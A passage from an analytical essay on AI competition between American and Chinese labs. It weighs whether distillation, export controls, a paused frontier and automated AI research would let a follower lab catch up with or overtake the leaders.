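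AI Under Heaven also argues that a slowdown may be "no bad thing" for the United States, as long as Chinese labs feel under pressure to copy and Beijing approves. Its author, like ByteDance's founder, thinks that distillation helps a lab catch up but makes it harder to overtake. The author cites Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, which describes how the Soviet Union kept itself in second place by ordering engineers to copy American chips exactly. The comparison is weaker for a frontier that has stopped, because the American chip industry kept improving. If it had stopped, the Soviet engineers would eventually have caught up by copying.

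Anthropic, which is more worried, describes two possible futures in a post about 2028. In one, Washington tightens export controls and disrupts distillation, and the United States keeps its advantage in computing. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Both futures assume that American labs keep developing new models, so neither covers what would happen if those labs stopped.

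ByteDance may eventually provide some evidence. According to the Hindustan Times, its founder, Zhang Yiming, acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing the company to fall behind. If ByteDance falls back by a few months and then holds steady, that would suggest a level effect, while a gap that keeps growing would suggest a rate effect. But AI Under Heaven says ByteDance had banned distillation of closed models since 2023, in which case the new rule may have changed less than the reports suggest. ByteDance can also still read about new frontier models and imitate what they do, which a follower couldn't do if the frontier stopped producing them.

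### Can a lab with fewer chips take the lead?

Epoch AI argues that copying methods and distilling models mainly help a poorer lab catch up, and that only original innovation gives it a chance to overtake. Epoch AI also expects richer labs to innovate faster, so it doubts that poorer ones can compete at the frontier. OpenAI and Google, which both have large amounts of computing power, developed modern language models, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models.

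Some Chinese researchers share part of this view. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't move from imitation to originality. Tang says Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing their underlying principles. He wants more work on what he calls the intelligence ceiling.

The best reply to Epoch AI's argument is that it is about a moving frontier. If the frontier stopped, a follower would no longer have to improve faster than its rivals to overtake them, but only to keep improving. A follower that has matched the last frontier model could, without any original ideas, train a larger one with the same methods, run more reinforcement learning or buy better data. Epoch AI itself says that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later, and it doubts the value of copying partly because richer labs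 make progress while poorer ones copy.

This reply seems convincing to me if the frontier stops completely for a year or more. It is weaker if the frontier only slows down, because the follower still has to beat its pace. It fails if the frontier labs are only delaying releases, because the follower is still competing against labs with far more chips, even though it can't see their latest models.

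AI systems that do AI research could change the answer in either direction. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains were noticeable but not yet decisive, and that they could widen the gap because richer labs can run more of the best systems. In September, Amodei cited AI's growing role in building its successors as one of his reasons for slowing down. If a frontier lab kept developing models without releasing them, it could use them to speed up its research, and its lead could grow faster than the last column of the table shows.

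A pause that restricts automated research would have the opposite effect if followers ignored it. Once a follower caught up, it would have a model as good as the frontier's last one and could use it in ways the paused labs couldn't. AI Under Heaven makes an exception to its argument for a Chinese lab that manages to distil a system that can improve itself, because Beijing would then never need to copy from the United States again. According to the Hindustan Times article, researchers at Chinese labs are less sure, and suggest that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have built.

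Suppose the follower's own research became twice as productive as soon as it caught up with the last frontier model, and that model was still on sale. After 12 months, the follower would be 16 points ahead instead of 8 if s were 0.2, but only 4 points ahead instead of 2 if s were 0.8. Doubling may be optimistic for a lab with few chips, since automated researchers need chips to run and to test their ideas.
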